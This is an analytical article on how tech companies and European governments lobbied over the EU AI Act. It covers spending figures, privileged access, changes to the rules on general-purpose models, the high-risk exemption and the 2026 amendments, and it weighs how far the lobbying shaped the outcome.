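Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculate the digital industry's annual lobbying budget from the Transparency Register. By their count, it rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The 2021 total covered 612 companies and associations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) identified 651.

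There is no comparable total for 2026. LobbyControl's €73 million figure for that year covers only the sector's 23 biggest spenders, each declaring at least €1 million, so it does not show that spending has halved. Declared spending by those 23 has risen by 57.8 per cent since 2020.

Organisations declare their spending in ranges, such as €100,000 to €199,999. The two watchdogs add up the lower ends, except in the range below €10,000, where they use the midpoint. A company that spent €190,000 therefore counts as €100,000. The total from Bank and colleagues also excludes 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors and 84 that have no figures because they are missing from the register. If the declarations are honest, the real total is higher.

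Some of the declared figures are inaccurate, with errors in both directions. After a complaint by the two watchdogs in 2025, the register's staff investigated suspicious entries from every sector, and corrections worth €47.7 million followed. About 95 per cent of that sum came from reductions and deleted entries. The corrections do not show that the watchdogs' totals are inflated, because the watchdogs remove implausibly large entries from their own ranking and have also found companies that seem to declare too little. The figures also lag, since organisations update them once a year.

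These totals cover lobbying on every EU law, so they don't show how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act. They also include companies other than US Big Tech. In 2021 only 20 per cent of the companies had their head office in the United States, although Bank and colleagues thought the real share was higher because some, like Facebook, had registered through European subsidiaries.

The biggest budgets belong mostly to American companies. Google declared €5.75 million in 2021, Facebook €5.5 million and Microsoft €5.25 million. By 2025 Meta was spending €10 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Staff numbers are harder to interpret. Google had the largest budget in 2021 but declared the equivalent of only five full-time lobbyists, compared with fourteen at Facebook and nineteen at Huawei.

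### Access that the numbers leave out

In a tally of meetings, a chief executive's conversation with a commissioner counts the same as a lobbyist's appointment with a cabinet adviser. In 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies came in person. Sam Altman of OpenAI toured Brussels and several national capitals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day, according to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Few consumer groups or small software firms could expect such access. Pichai and one of the commissioners, Thierry Breton, announced a voluntary "AI Pact" for the period before the law applied. Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month later.

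Companies also hired people who already knew the institutions. Three-quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had worked for an EU or national public body, according to Schyns. Aura Salla joined Facebook as a lobbyist three months after leaving the Commission, and emails show that she later arranged a meeting with a member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet. She has since become an MEP. In 2026 seven watchdog groups argued that she should have declared a possible conflict of interest before becoming rapporteur on changes to EU data rules (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026, *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*). Salla denied any wrongdoing and said she had sold her Meta shares in 2023.

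European companies did the same. The French start-up Mistral AI put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of its EU relations.

Big Tech gained some of its most useful access before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Business held nearly half the seats on the expert group the Commission set up in 2018, and nine of the group's academic and civil society members had funding ties to Big Tech, according to Schyns. One was Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe and worked at CEPS, which later led the Commission's cost study. Another was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who joined a short-lived Google advisory council while serving in the group. Both said they saw no conflict of interest, and the Commission did not consider the members' ties serious enough to exclude them.

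Funding alone does not show that an expert argued for a sponsor. A more telling account comes from Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor in the group, who said it had deleted his proposed "red lines" (uses of AI that would never be acceptable). He called the result "ethics-washing". Google's representative also reportedly suggested copying a phrase from the company's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations.

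Some lobbyists also seem to have known what was happening inside the trilogues. In an "updated position" dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked member states to cover only the most capable models. The press reported the plan for tiered duties four days later, on 17 October. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft clearly had inside knowledge of the talks.

That is plausible, but a gap of four days does not prove it. Google had made a similar request in early September, so the idea was circulating well before the press report. Microsoft could have heard it from a negotiator, another company or general talk in Brussels. An official may also have told the company deliberately, to find out how it would react. Whatever the source, a company that could revise its position while the negotiators were still discussing an idea had an advantage over groups that had to wait for the news.

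## Did the lobbying change the law?

The final Act gave the large model makers some of what they had asked for, but it still set specific rules for general-purpose models, which Microsoft and the trade groups had most wanted to avoid. It is much harder to say whether lobbying caused the concessions, because European start-ups, several governments and some MEPs wanted similar changes.

### How the text on general-purpose AI changed

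The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council proposed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that this came after intense lobbying by Big Tech companies. The delay suited those companies, though it may also have suited governments that had not agreed on the details.

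In March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs went much further, proposing to class systems as high-risk if they could produce complex texts without human oversight. This would have included ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Parliament did not adopt the proposal. Its June 2023 position instead included Article 28b, which set separate, lighter duties for foundation models.

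Those duties would still have required real changes from developers. Researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with the draft and found that developers largely failed to comply, often because they disclosed little about copyrighted data and energy use. But Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems had been much broader.

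The tiers that negotiators discussed in October would have set stricter rules for the most advanced models. Makers of "very capable" models would have faced regular checks by independent auditors. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would be in this group, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the model makers to regulate themselves and the law to cover only high-risk applications. The rules could then have applied to the ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model behind it (Meyer 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Parliament's negotiators walked out. Voss, who had opposed the rapporteurs in March, now defended binding rules for models. The Commission offered a compromise under which the makers of particularly powerful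 models would have to document them and accept official monitoring.

The December deal went further. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. *Article 55* adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. Their providers must reduce these risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses.

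### Requests and outcomes

The table compares the main requests with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. "Met" means only that the text matches the request.

| Request | What the Act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI should not be high-risk by default (OpenAI, Google) | The high-risk category depends on a system's intended use (Article 6) | Met |
| No separate rules for general-purpose AI (Microsoft, BSA) | A separate chapter has duties for model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | Refused |
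| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Providers must publish a summary of all training content (Article 53) | Refused |
| No compulsory use of independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers must test models with systemic risk but need not use outside experts (Article 55) | Met |
| No environmental reporting (Google, Meta), or only energy efficiency (Microsoft) | Technical documentation must include energy consumption (Article 53 and Annex XI) | Partly met |
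| No labelling duty for text (Microsoft, Google) | Providers must mark AI-generated text, as well as audio, images and video (Article 50) | Refused |
| Companies should assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk, without notifying the authorities (Microsoft) | Companies make the assessment but must register the system (Article 6) | Partly met |

On copyright, the final law was worse for the companies than Parliament's draft, which had asked for a summary of copyrighted material only. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover private datasets, data scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, among other sources. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the summary is meant to provide transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and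 data protection. But because a summary doesn't list every work, an author may still be unable to tell whether a company used a particular book.

Some other outcomes also need qualifying. Providers don't have to bring in independent experts, but Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint them when it evaluates a model itself. Providers give energy figures to the authorities on request, not to the public, and the Act doesn't require them to report water use, so the result is close to Microsoft's narrower wording. The marking on AI-generated text has to be machine-readable, so a reader may never notice it. Publishers must openly tell readers that AI wrote a text only if it is published to inform them on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

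Google's paper of October 2023 also had mixed results. Google opposed a separate tier for general-purpose systems "at scale", and the Act has none. But the Act uses computing power to identify risky models, which Google had argued against. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Google also got a code of practice, but companies use it to show that they meet binding duties, not as a replacement for them.

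### The exemption from the high-risk list

Under the 2021 proposal, a system in a listed field, such as employment, was automatically high-risk. Parliament added an opt-out in June 2023. During the trilogues that followed, the Commission proposed a filter with three conditions, which providers would apply to their own systems.

More than a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement against this "dangerous loophole". Parliament's legal service also objected, writing that the compromise left "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, which seemed to conflict with the law's aim. The negotiators made some adjustments and agreed on the filter in principle in late October.

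The European Commission's *Article 6* has the final version, with four conditions. A listed system can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

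The provider has to write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. Microsoft got its wish that providers hand over the assessment on request, but registration at least lets the authorities find out that the system exists.

The legal service's objection still has force, since nobody has to check the provider's reasoning in advance. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly does this, so its maker could not claim the exemption by arguing that the product only advises a recruiter. The maker of a tool that helps write job descriptions, the example OpenAI gave in 2022, would have a much better case.

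### Did OpenAI get what it asked for?

The best-known claim that lobbying worked comes from a June 2023 TIME article, in which Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the law. That text was Parliament's negotiating position, six months before a political deal on the Act. It left out an amendment that OpenAI had asked lawmakers to delete, which covered AI content that could pass for human work. "They got what they asked for," Chander told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

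The final Act also avoids treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default and exempts systems with little influence on decisions, so the confusion over the text does not refute the claim. The order of events is a more serious problem for the claim. OpenAI sent its white paper in September 2022, but six months later the rapporteurs, the two MEPs in charge, were still proposing to classify ChatGPT as high-risk, so the paper had evidently not persuaded them by then.

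Parliament dropped the proposal after Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and AmCham EU lobbied heavily in the spring and some within Parliament objected. The result matched OpenAI's request, as Chander says, but it also matched requests from Google, Microsoft, a group of trade associations and the US government. The published documents don't show whose arguments persuaded Parliament.

How successful the companies look also depends on what the final Act is compared with. It is clearly better for them than the rapporteurs' proposal of March 2023, but worse than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not regulate general-purpose models at all. The 2021 text is probably the less useful comparison, since some rules for large models were likely once ChatGPT had made such models a political issue. The right comparison would be with the law the EU would have passed without the lobbying, but nobody knows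 what that law would have contained.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Domestic interests provide a good explanation for the objection of November 2023 that does not depend on American companies. France hoped that Mistral AI would build a European rival to ChatGPT. The start-up had launched in May and raised €105 million within four weeks. Germany's government supported Aleph Alpha, a language model developer that was backed by SAP and Bosch and had recently raised $500 million. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, told diplomats and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. Meyer thinks these domestic interests were the likely motive. They explain Italy's position less well, since neither company is Italian.

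Cédric O, the former minister working for Mistral and a close ally of President Macron, wrote that the rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies, together with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the venture capital investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. The letter warned of disproportionate compliance costs, liability risks and a productivity gap between Europe and the United States. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, publicly criticised O for working on his former portfolio.

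Mistral had ties to Big Tech. Its founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major investor. In February 2024, after the member states' ambassadors had approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership with the company. None of this shows that Google or Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. As a small company training its own models, Mistral had obvious reasons to want fewer rules, and the American companies stood to benefit from its campaign whether or not they had encouraged it.

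The final text contains one concession that fits this explanation well. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) available for anyone to use and modify, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Mistral had released its first model this way. But the companies did not get their larger demand, which was to keep binding rules for models out of the law, even though the governments of France, Germany and Italy supported them.

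Other groups lobbied in the opposite direction. The creative industries wanted model makers to disclose where their training data came from, and consumer and digital rights groups wanted binding rules for the models themselves. The final Act's chapter on general-purpose AI is closer to these demands than to Microsoft's view in 2022 that the Act didn't need one. If a match between request and outcome is proof of influence, then these groups influenced the law too.

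Neither side was satisfied with the deal, Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*. CCIA welcomed the chance for developers to show that a system was not high-risk, but predicted that the Act would drive AI companies out of Europe. The consumer organisation BEUC said that virtual assistants would be "basically unregulated". These reactions are weak evidence of who won, because lobby groups have a strong incentive to keep complaining while lawmakers are still working on the details.

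### What academic studies have measured

Academic research has not settled the question of influence either. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examined what organisations wanted before the Act existed, using 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, 201 of them from businesses and business associations. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses rated the importance of mandatory requirements at 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

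Businesses therefore wanted laxer rules than other groups but still supported regulation, at least in public and in general terms. The study measures preferences, not whether anyone got what they wanted. The consultation took place well before ChatGPT, and the questions Tallberg and colleagues used covered matters such as training data and human oversight, not who should be responsible for a general-purpose model. They excluded non-EU organisations that didn't report an office in the EU, so some American companies may be missing.

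*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own benefit and away from the public interest. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and identifies 249 instances in the articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods around international AI summits, the first of which included the final AI Act negotiations.

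Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to quantify the extent of capture and that their results cannot show effects on regulation. Many of the instances they recorded have little to do with lawmaking, such as companies disregarding existing copyright or privacy law. The selection of articles also mattered a lot, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Mechanisms were hard to identify consistently. The two people who read each article initially identified no mechanism in common in 35 of the 100 cases, although they later settled their differences by discussion. The study is much more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as evidence about the AI Act.

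Comparing a company's proposed wording with the law can give stronger evidence of influence. In 2026, for example, researchers of EU lobbying could point to a rule on data centres with wording almost identical to Microsoft's. Shared interests alone are unlikely to produce such a close match. Meta's 134-page table could be compared with the AI Act in the same way, but Corporate Europe Observatory reported on it before the December deal, when there was no final text. Even a close match would not prove influence, since Meta may have copied phrases from earlier drafts.

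### What has changed since 2024

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues, citing earlier criticism, write that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. However, the code is stricter than Article 55 on outside testing, because it in many cases calls for independent evaluators to examine models with systemic risk. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

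In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the view of Birhane and colleagues, the Commission's wider simplification effort uncritically adopted an industry demand. The two explanations are compatible, since late standards were a real problem and also a convenient argument for companies that wanted more time.

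The amendments combined concessions to industry with new restrictions. Companies that use the high-risk exemption still have to register their systems but can supply less information. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking its output. The EU also banned AI systems for creating sexual images of real people without their consent, and it widened the AI Office's power to supervise applications that a company builds on its own models. The four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models stayed in place.
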